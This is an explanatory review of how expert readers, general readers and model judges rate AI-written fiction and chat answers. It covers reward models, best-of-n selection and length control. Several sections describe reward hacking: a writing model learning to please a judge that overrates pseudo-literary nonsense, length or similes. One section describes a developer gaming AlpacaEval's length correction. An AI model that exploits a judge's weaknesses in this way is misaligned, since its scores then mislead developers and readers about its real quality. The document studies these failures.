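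### Percentages and odds ratios

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt.

| AI text | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers | Style, experts | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3 | 50.3 | 16.7 | 45.5 |
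| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 80.3 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of a choice are the probability that a reader makes it divided by the probability that the reader doesn't. General readers chose the fine-tuned excerpt as the better written 69.9% of the time, so its odds were 0.699 / 0.301, or 2.32. The odds for the human excerpt were the reverse, 0.301 / 0.699, or 0.43. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

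odds ratio = 2.32 / 0.43 ≈ 5.4

A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, a higher ratio means they preferred the AI text, and a lower ratio means they preferred the human text. At the reported ratio of 5.42, general readers chose the AI text 2.3 times as often as the human text, not five times as often.

For prompted text, the odds ratio for quality was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. For fine-tuned text, it was 1.87 among experts and 5.42 among general readers. The odds ratio for style rose from 0.16 for prompted text to 8.16 for fine-tuned text among experts, and from 1.06, which is close to no preference, to 16.65 among general readers.

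The experts' 0.13 combines results that differed quite a lot between models. Against GPT-4o and Gemini, experts chose the human excerpt about four times in five. Against Claude, they chose it 57% of the time, with a confidence interval of 46% to 67%. That interval includes 50%, so they may have had no preference.

The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model's prose is also uncertain. Their 270 judgements on quality cover only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. The analysis allows for differences between readers but not between excerpts, so the reported interval of 52% to 64% is probably too narrow. This matters less for the style result because that effect is large.

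The companion paper reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of pairs, whereas the percentages in the table imply about 73%. Its figure is higher because it counts the majority verdict of the three experts on each pair, and a majority vote exaggerates a preference that most individuals share. The companion paper also had only 131 general readers and found no significant difference between them and the experts after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, the difference is clear, and they favour the fine-tuned text by a wider margin than the experts do.

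### Agreement within each group

Experts agreed with one another about the quality of prompted text more than general readers did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. For text from fine-tuned models, kappa rose to 0.67 among experts but only to 0.12 among general readers.

Averaged over the three models, experts chose the fine-tuned excerpts 58% of the time and general readers chose the prompted excerpts 57% of the time. These averages are similar, but the votes behind them were distributed differently because experts agreed with each other far more. A kappa of 0.67 implies that two experts shown the same pair picked the same excerpt about 84% of the time, so the fine-tuned model must have clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others. A kappa of 0.08 implies that two general readers picked the same excerpt only about 55% of the time, so most pairs split fairly evenly, with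 a slight lean towards AI.

That lean is well established, since it rests on 2,850 judgements, but it is a weak guide to how any particular reader will choose or how any particular excerpt will fare. By a rough calculation, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single general reader on slightly more than 60% of the prompted pairs. A model judge that agreed with "human preferences" 60% of the time would therefore be close to the best possible score if the humans were general readers, but would be doing poorly if they were experts.

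We can't tell from kappa why the general readers disagreed. The pairs may have been close calls, or readers may have had firm but conflicting tastes, like the people who compared news summaries for Zhang and colleagues. Some may have been careless. The researchers excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two excerpts of up to 450 words takes several minutes, so this check would catch only the worst cases. Requiring participants to explain each choice in two or three sentences is a better safeguard.

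If the two groups are pooled, the overall preference depends on the mix of readers. When judging quality, experts chose prompted GPT-4o's text over the human text 19% of the time, and general readers chose it 62% of the time. Combined in the study's own proportions, three experts to 19 general readers, they chose the AI text 56% of the time, but giving the groups equal weight lowers that to 41%. Chakrabarty and colleagues pool readers when they report results for each author, and those readers preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpt on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. General readers supplied 63 of the 72 judgements per author, so these results can't show that experts preferred the AI text for nearly every author.

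### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the two groups' written explanations. General readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well, seemed organised or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

Two passages imitating Tony Tulathimutte described a man who comes out as gay in an email to his family, friends and colleagues. An expert preferred the fine-tuned model's version for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", which conveyed the man's humour and his immersion in the internet. A general reader had to reread that version and preferred the human-written one for its simple language. Another general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace's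 own sentences are often long, but readers who judged quality had no passage by him for comparison.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the difference. Readers were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency defined as natural and smooth writing. Voice and originality weren't mentioned, so they could count only as part of effectiveness. General readers who rewarded smooth, clear prose were following the instructions, perhaps more literally than the experts did.

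Experts tended to notice the same faults. All three who compared a human imitation of Tulathimutte with GPT-4o's prompted version preferred the human one, and two of them objected to a simile that likened the following weeks to an overcooked noodle. But experts did not always apply the standards they claimed to hold. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which excerpts were AI-generated. One admitted looking "primarily for just readability", possibly at the expense of something more unusual. The interviews covered only pairs in which an AI excerpt had won, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts departed from their standards.

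### Did clichés cause the reversal?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that experts changed their preference because fine-tuning removed habits typical of AI prose, such as clichés. Part of their evidence comes from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

To measure clichés, the researchers had a Claude model list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers went through the lists separately, and only the phrases that both accepted counted towards the score:

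cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés / all words in the excerpt)

Cliché density had a correlation of 0.60 with the Pangram score. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two variables operates through a third. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high Pangram scores, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this relation. After fine-tuning, its share was 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis left out general readers because they did not penalise text that Pangram scored as likely AI-generated.

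Clichés explained only about one-sixth of the relation. Together with two other features of style, they explained about one-quarter.

The Pangram score also adds little to what the researchers already knew, because it nearly matched authorship. It was close to 1 for nearly all the prompted AI excerpts and close to 0 for nearly all the human ones. The odds ratio on quality was 0.13 both for moving from one end of Pangram's scale to the other and for AI text against human text. The experts' dislike of detectable text is therefore mostly the same result as their preference for the human excerpts. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only one of the 30 AI excerpts, which leaves very little variation to analyse.

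Fine-tuning reduced clichés, but it also changed vocabulary, voice and rhythm. To test the effect of clichés directly, researchers could remove them from the prompted excerpts, change nothing else, and give both versions to new experts.

### Labels that name a human or an AI

The readers of the imitations did not know which excerpts were AI-generated, so their choices don't show how they would react if a publisher disclosed that a book was AI-generated. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University (*Judgment and Decision Making*, August 2026), examined the effect of such information. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a human or an AI, sometimes falsely.

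According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by a further 3%. AI stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

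The evidence for the effect of labels is stronger than the evidence that readers prefer AI stories. The same stories appeared with both labels, so the quality of the writing can't explain the difference between labels. The comparison of human and AI writing depends on three stories of each kind, so one weak human story could skew the result, and recruiting more readers wouldn't correct that.

The effect of the label was also smaller than the gap between the two sets of stories. If the effects add up, a truthfully labelled AI story would still have scored about 3% higher for quality than a truthfully labelled human one.

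Sears and Weisberg also had 905 other adults read stories of both kinds and guess who wrote them. Il Foglio reports that they were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, while random guessing would give about 50%. People who reported more expertise with AI did better, but those who reported expertise in fiction did not. The experts who rated very short stories for Ismayilzada and colleagues guessed far more accurately, perhaps because they had read hundreds of the stories.

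Other experiments have found that readers give lower ratings to work labelled as AI-written. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes one in which the label lowered ratings whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story. In a much larger project, researchers ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. They tried changing the story's perspective, describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the label's effect on ratings, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

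Labels affect model judges too. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) describes a study by Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals, who showed 556 people and a panel of language models two versions of a text and asked which better captured a given style. Both groups favoured a text more when its label named a human author, and the models did so more strongly. So a model judge that prefers AI stories when it sees no names could rank the same stories differently if the prompt said who wrote them.

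### Whose taste should a judge match?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that researchers should recruit experts to assess writing quality. Experts agree with each other more often than general readers do, so a small panel can give a fairly stable verdict, and other people can check the experts' reasons against the text. Wide reading also helps experts recognise clichés.

However, experts can agree because they had the same education. The 28 experts in this study were aged between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States. As Chakrabarty and Dhillon recount, American writing programmes have urged students to find their voice since the 1960s, and these experts rewarded voice, among other qualities. Romance editors or critics from another country might agree just as closely on a different standard. The experts had also written the human excerpts, so they may have favoured work by people with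 similar training, although they still preferred the fine-tuned model.

The opposing view is that fiction should be judged by the people it is written for. On this view, a thriller succeeds if its readers enjoy it, even if a creative-writing teacher would mark it down. The imitation study concerned a partly legal question, whether AI imitations could take sales from the authors whose books trained the models. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider general readers the better guide for that purpose because those readers more closely resemble the book-buying public. They also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

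Choosing a short passage in a blind test is different from buying a book, though. Holloway reports in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that Chakrabarty has also studied more than 14,000 self-published books, and that those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Buyers may have disliked the idea of AI authorship, or the books may have been worse or had less marketing.

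If readers care who wrote a book, it isn't obvious that a judge should ignore authorship. Knowing the author biases a comparison of the words on the page, but it is relevant to predicting how much people will enjoy a book they know to be AI-generated.

The general readers in the imitation study may not have been the intended readers either. They needed a degree, a childhood spent speaking English and a good record on Prolific, but they did not have to like literary fiction. Someone who reads Wallace for pleasure may welcome a very long sentence without having any training in writing. For their study of book summaries, Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the novels by choice. Researchers studying imitations could similarly ask people who know several of an author's books which excerpt they would rather continue reading. These readers might agree with the experts on voice and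 with the general readers on clarity, in which case a judge built for them would need to match both preferences.

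## Model judges as a training signal for fiction

Which readers a judge should match matters even more when developers use the judge to train a model to write fiction. A flawed judge produces a wrong ranking when it is used only for evaluation, but training on its scores also changes the stories, because the model learns to write whatever the judge overrates.

### How selection magnifies a judge's errors

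The simplest way to use a judge's scores is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 199 in every 200 drafts of the lighthouse story are ordinary, with quality spread evenly from 4 to 8 out of 10, and that the judge scores them correctly. The remaining draft is impressive-sounding nonsense that deserves a 2, but the judge gives it 9.5.

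| Drafts to choose from | Chance that nonsense wins | Judge's average score for the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 39% | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.5 | 2.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten drafts improves the story, but choosing from 1,000 nearly always picks nonsense, even though the judge's scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is hard to foresee from an ordinary test of the judge, which would show that the judge scores 99.5% of drafts correctly.

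Training can have the same effect with fewer drafts per story. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's drafts and adjusts the model to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each round makes the nonsense more common, so a style that appeared in one draft in 200 could become the model's usual style.

Random errors in a judge's scores do less harm than a consistent bias. If the errors vary as much as the drafts' quality does, half of the highest-scoring draft's apparent lead is typically luck. With a standard deviation of one point for each, the highest-scoring of ten drafts would typically score 2.2 points above the average draft and still be 1.1 points better. Random errors also have no pattern for a model to learn during training, whereas a model can learn to add similes if the judge consistently scores them highly.

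The judge used in training will score the trained model's stories higher than the old ones even if the writing is no better, so its scores can't show whether the stories have improved. That requires human readers or a judge with different biases.

### GPT models and pseudo-literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models overrate some kinds of nonsense. AFP described his experiments in March 2026 in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published by The Star. Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many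 times. He tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, all of which OpenAI has since replaced.

The models gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which includes the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". They consistently rated nonsense higher, even when their reasoning features were switched on to make them work through a question before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated the argument, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

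The Star gives no scores or ratings by people, so it's unclear how large the effect is or how strange a sentence had to be before the models rated it higher. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, thought people could exploit the effect in automated processes, such as the review of journal submissions by language models. But he doubted that people are very different. Some readers might well rate three flat sentences lower than a baffling one that could have come from an experimental poem. Having a panel of readers rate the same versions would show whether the models' ratings are unusual.

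An earlier experiment, which did have a human comparison, found a related weakness well before GPT-5. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on pseudo-profound statements, which sound deep but mean little. The models used the same five-point scale on which 198 people had rated such statements in a 2015 study by Pennycook and colleagues. The paper concluded that the models' ratings were too generous.

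The Llama model that judged short stories for Tutone and colleagues tended to give higher scores to predictable wording. Predictability can't explain the high ratings of Heilig's extreme sentences, which are far from predictable. The GPT models may instead have rated the sentences highly because they contained words that often appear in ambitious fiction, whether or not the words made sense together. That would fit the categories Heilig used, but testing it would require varying the vocabulary separately from whether the sentences make sense.

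Heilig measured ratings, not the effects of training, but he warns that such preferences could pass from one model to the next because companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work during development. The effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but successive models from one company are likely to share training data and methods, which could preserve a preference without any model judge. The ratings therefore don't show that OpenAI trained its models to write fiction for a judge with this weakness. Researchers could test the effect of such training by training two copies of a writing model with different judges and comparing their stories.

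After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases were public by then, so they could also have reached the model in another way. Either way, recognising particular phrases wouldn't prevent it from overrating new ones.

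### Reward models trained on Reddit votes

Developers can train a judge on people's choices instead of using a general-purpose model. The trained judge, called a reward model, usually gives each text a single score. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides pairs of stories for this training, taken from WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where Tutone and colleagues also got their human stories. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better.

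The researchers filtered the pairs because raw vote counts would be a poor guide. They kept only stories with at least ten upvotes, and only pairs in which the counts differed by at least 25%. The story with more upvotes also had to be the later one, because earlier stories have longer to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

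A pairwise reward model learns from such pairs through a loss function, a formula for how wrong its scores are. If r(winner) and r(loser) are the scores it gives the two stories,

loss = −ln σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first story wins, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of the actual result | Loss |
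|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every story's score would not change it. A story with a high score would probably beat others like it, but it isn't necessarily good.

The formula also doesn't account for why a story won. If longer stories usually win, a model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. Fein and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model on 1.03 million pairs without balancing for length. It strongly preferred longer stories and was only 70% accurate on the test pairs. Another version, trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about timing, reached only 65%. Both did worse than a model trained on the much smaller filtered set. The test somewhat favours the filtered set, because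 the researchers filtered the test pairs in the same way, but the results do show that adding more votes doesn't correct a bias in them.

Untrained judges also did fairly well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more upvotes in 73% of test pairs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 70%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 58% without training. The best reward model, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 78%. A second type of reward model, which picks the better story without scoring either, did about as well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained it to write out its reasons first.

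The five-point lead over Claude partly reflects knowledge of Reddit. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also depend on humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. In the 50 pairs they read themselves, winners often had a twist or a clever joke, but grammatical mistakes were not typical of losers.

They also used a program to find story features that predicted the votes. Some are plausible signs of quality, such as detailed accounts of a character's thoughts. But the feature with the largest effect was sustained first-person narration, which made a story less likely to win. A writing model trained on this forum's votes might therefore learn to avoid the first person, which would please these voters without improving its fiction. These features alone predicted 61% of results, so the reward model must have learned a lot that nobody has identified.

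A further experiment came closer to using the reward model for selection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Crowdworkers who were shown the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked story for each prompt preferred the highest-ranked one 56.4% of the time.

This result only weakly supports Fein and colleagues' conclusion that their model works on AI-written stories, because separating the best of 64 stories from the worst should be much easier than separating two picked at random. Stories that one company's models write for the same prompt may be so alike that readers have little reason to prefer one over another. If so, the top story would rank first largely because of the judge's errors. The crowdworkers may also have had different tastes from Reddit voters, or from each other.

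### Pairs without obvious errors

Many reward models do very well on standard tests, where the worse answer often contains a mistake or ignores the instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how they do when both texts are competent. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, all written by language models, in genres from fiction and poetry to advertising and product manuals.

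An automatic filter first removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of texts qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths did not differ greatly. The table shows how often each type of judge chose the preferred text. The ranges count each model's English and Chinese results separately.

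| Type of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only give a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Reward models that write reasons first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |
| Untrained model judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |

The base model or its training may explain the 81.8% better than reasoning does. Ying and colleagues emphasise that score and suggest that a reward model may need to reason before it can judge style, but it is the English result of a single model. Another model of the same type and size, built on a different base model, scored 56.8% on the same pairs. Reasoning ability also made no consistent difference among the untrained judges, and in LitBench, written reasons reduced accuracy.

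Some judges' results are too far from 50% to be explained by guessing, even though the averages are close to 50%. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance, chose the preferred English text 68.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 65.7% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs. With 600 pairs, guessing would almost never produce a score that low, so o3 must have tended to favour something the annotators marked down. Training a model on o3's judgements could make its writing worse by the annotators' standard.

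One possible explanation for o3's errors is misplaced technical language. Under the scoring guidelines, annotators were supposed to mark down awkward or inappropriately technical words, such as "quantum" in a text unrelated to science. Heilig's GPT models gave high ratings to a street scene full of such words. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether o3's errors cluster on pairs in which the rejected text contains more jargon.

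The pairs are also less closely matched than Ying and colleagues claim. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts explain much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792, but length could still have helped some judges. Testing how accurate a judge would be if it always picked the longer text would show how much length could have helped.

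Two of the four reward models that only give scores are also poor evidence. One, AceMath, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its failure with poetry is no surprise. Its English results are identical to those of a much larger model in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

Ying and colleagues stress that accuracy varied widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes occur in Chinese poetry, which probably had only 11 pairs, since almost every model's percentage there is a multiple of one-eleventh. If so, 18.2% means two correct answers. English scriptwriting gives somewhat better evidence of a real problem. It seems to have had 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50%. If the judges share a preference that annotators don't, a writing model trained on their average score would learn that preference.

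### A reward model trained on professional edits

Votes and ratings show which of two texts people prefer, but not why. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used edits instead. Professional writers had revised 1,282 AI-written passages of 150 to 400 words, making about eight changes to each, and every passage had quality scores from before and after editing. Because both versions follow the same instruction and share most of their wording, the comparison isolates what the editor changed, such as a cliché or an unnecessary explanation.

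The researchers trained models on 1,000 of these passages to pick the edited version, to predict the quality scores, or to do both. A fairly small model that learned both tasks did best. They tested this model on five collections of pairs, and Fein and colleagues later ran their Reddit-trained reward model on the same collections. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Pangram is the AI-text detector from the study of imitations.

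| Pairs | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | o3, untrained | GPT-4o, untrained | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Professional and AI stories (Art or Artifice) | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| AI drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Award-winning authors and imitators (Style Mimic) | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
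| AI answers with users' votes (LM Arena) | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The edit-trained model's average depends heavily on the first row. Without that row, its lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. Pangram's perfect score in that row implies that the human text is always the correct answer, so a judge can succeed by recognising AI prose. GPT-4o chose the AI text more than nine times in ten, which fits the evidence on self-preference.

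The reward model trained on Reddit votes scored close to chance on professional edits, and the one trained on edits scored close to chance on users' votes, which developers also use for training. The Reddit-trained model did best on the only collection in which people wrote both texts, as people had also written the stories it was trained on. So a developer who chooses one of these reward models also chooses whose taste the writing model will learn, and for which kind of text.

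Chakrabarty and colleagues also used their reward model for best-of-n selection. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the two models trained on the professional edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft by finding weak phrases and rewriting them. Without relying on the reward model's scores, nine professional writers ranked each draft against its highest-scoring revision and one chosen at random from the revisions that scored at least as high as the draft.

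The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from selection rather than revision alone. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. They preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than three points.

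It is encouraging that the largest leads in score were the most reliable. If the reward model had been picking texts that merely exploited its weaknesses, those leads should have been among the least reliable. However, choosing from 20 revisions of one draft is mild selection. In the lighthouse example, choosing from ten drafts also worked well, and the harm appeared only with more drafts.

The reward model assesses a narrower range of qualities in fiction than its scores might suggest. Its training passages are too short to show whether a plot works, and removing clichés from a dull scene may leave it dull. The training text was also almost entirely AI-written, so Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the model with 180 extra paragraphs by people. They gave a score of 10 to every paragraph from five award-winning authors and 7.5 to every paragraph from published creative-writing students.

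The retrained reward model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models working from short prompts ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed prompts, the best language models scored about 7, and creative-writing students given the same detail scored 8.6. The researchers conclude that the language models, all from 2025 or earlier, were far behind trained writers. That may be true, but all the new high-scoring examples were by people, so the reward model could have learned to reward signs of human authorship. A writing model trained on its scores might learn to sound human without telling a better story.

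None of these three studies trained a writing model on its reward model's scores, so they don't show how far a developer could safely take such training. Researchers could investigate this by extending the best-of-20 experiment to select the highest-scoring version from sets of 20, 200 and 2,000, then asking new readers to compare the winners. If the scores kept rising but readers stopped seeing any improvement, the researchers would know roughly how much selection they could do before the reward model's scores stopped matching readers' judgements.

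## Public votes on chat answers: length and formatting

The best-known ranking of language models comes from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, the two tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote. But visitors don't have to check any facts, or even read both answers to the end.

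### From votes to a ranking

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single number for its strength, β. The difference between two strengths predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A wins 60% of its contests with B, its odds of winning are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds), which is 0.405. If B also wins 60% of its contests with C, A is stronger than C by 0.81 and should beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Arena then converts them to an Elo-style scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

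*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind this calculation. The votes must be a fair sample of each model's results, a chain of contests must connect all the models, and preferences must be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Real preferences may not be consistent. Voters could prefer A to B for recipes and B to A for stories, and a single strength for each model can't represent both.

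### Adding length and formatting to the calculation

Visitors may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. To estimate how much this matters, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, counted each answer's tokens (words or parts of words), headings, passages in bold and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total. For length, this gives

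z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives a z of 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33. The same 20-token difference therefore produces a much larger z when both answers are short.

Li and colleagues then added the four features, rescaled to make their effects comparable, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

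P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The program estimates the effects of style (γ) and the models' strengths (β) together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length and layout from one prompt to the next. Ranking the models by the resulting strengths is called style control.

Suppose a system wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is log-odds of 0.405, and its answers are one unit longer on the rescaled measure. If one unit of length adds 0.3 to the log-odds, as estimated from all the votes, the system's lead in strength is 0.405 − 0.3 = 0.105. Its adjusted win rate is σ(0.105), or about 53%, which estimates how often it would win if both systems wrote answers of the same length.

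Length had the largest effect of the four features. When Li and colleagues controlled for all four, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In March 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

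### The same correction for a model judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to a model judge. AlpacaEval is a test with 805 instructions, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with answers by GPT-4 Turbo itself, the baseline. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline. Dubois and colleagues fitted the judge's verdicts with a formula that has three parts:

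P(model beats baseline) = σ(difference in strength + φ × tanh(d) + effect of the instruction)

Here d is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations, and φ is the effect of length for that model. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set d to zero and averaged the predictions over all 805 instructions.

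They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the effect on the models' win rates, as percentages.

| Model | Concise: original | Concise: controlled | Standard: original | Standard: controlled | Detailed: original | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
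| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64%, before controlling for length. Controlling for length removed most of this gain, but less of Claude 2.1's gain, either because the correction is incomplete or because Claude's detailed answers really were better.

Length control also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking still included its voters' own preference for length, so the gain, if real, suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than the voters did.

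A developer could exploit the length correction by cutting answers to a few characters unless they were good and already about as long as the baseline's. The formula would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect in the formula lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that simply telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

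### When length is a merit

The main objection to these corrections is that the extra words in a longer answer may make it better. An overview of the Peterloo Massacre that reports the deaths and explains why the crowd had gathered will be longer than one that omits both. A voter may prefer the longer overview for its coverage, but the formula takes into account only that the longer text won. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a question that requires reasoning, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct.

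In the worked example, the correction subtracts the full 0.3. If voters awarded half of that for useful extra facts, the correction should subtract only 0.15, and the system's adjusted win rate would be 56% instead of 53%. Votes alone can't show how much of the 0.3 was awarded for useful facts.

Defenders of length control can reply that it has a different purpose, which is to compare how well models write at a given length. That is the right comparison if the user wants 300 words, and publishing both rankings lets readers choose. Developers can also manipulate length very easily, as the AlpacaEval results show, so an uncorrected ranking gives them a reason to make their models wordier.

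This reply is convincing for requests with an obvious length, but many requests have none. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* therefore proposes stating the length in the prompt. Judges can then compare the content of two 300-word overviews without correcting for length. When the user doesn't specify a length, a measure of coverage would help to show whether the extra words in a longer answer contain anything worth knowing.

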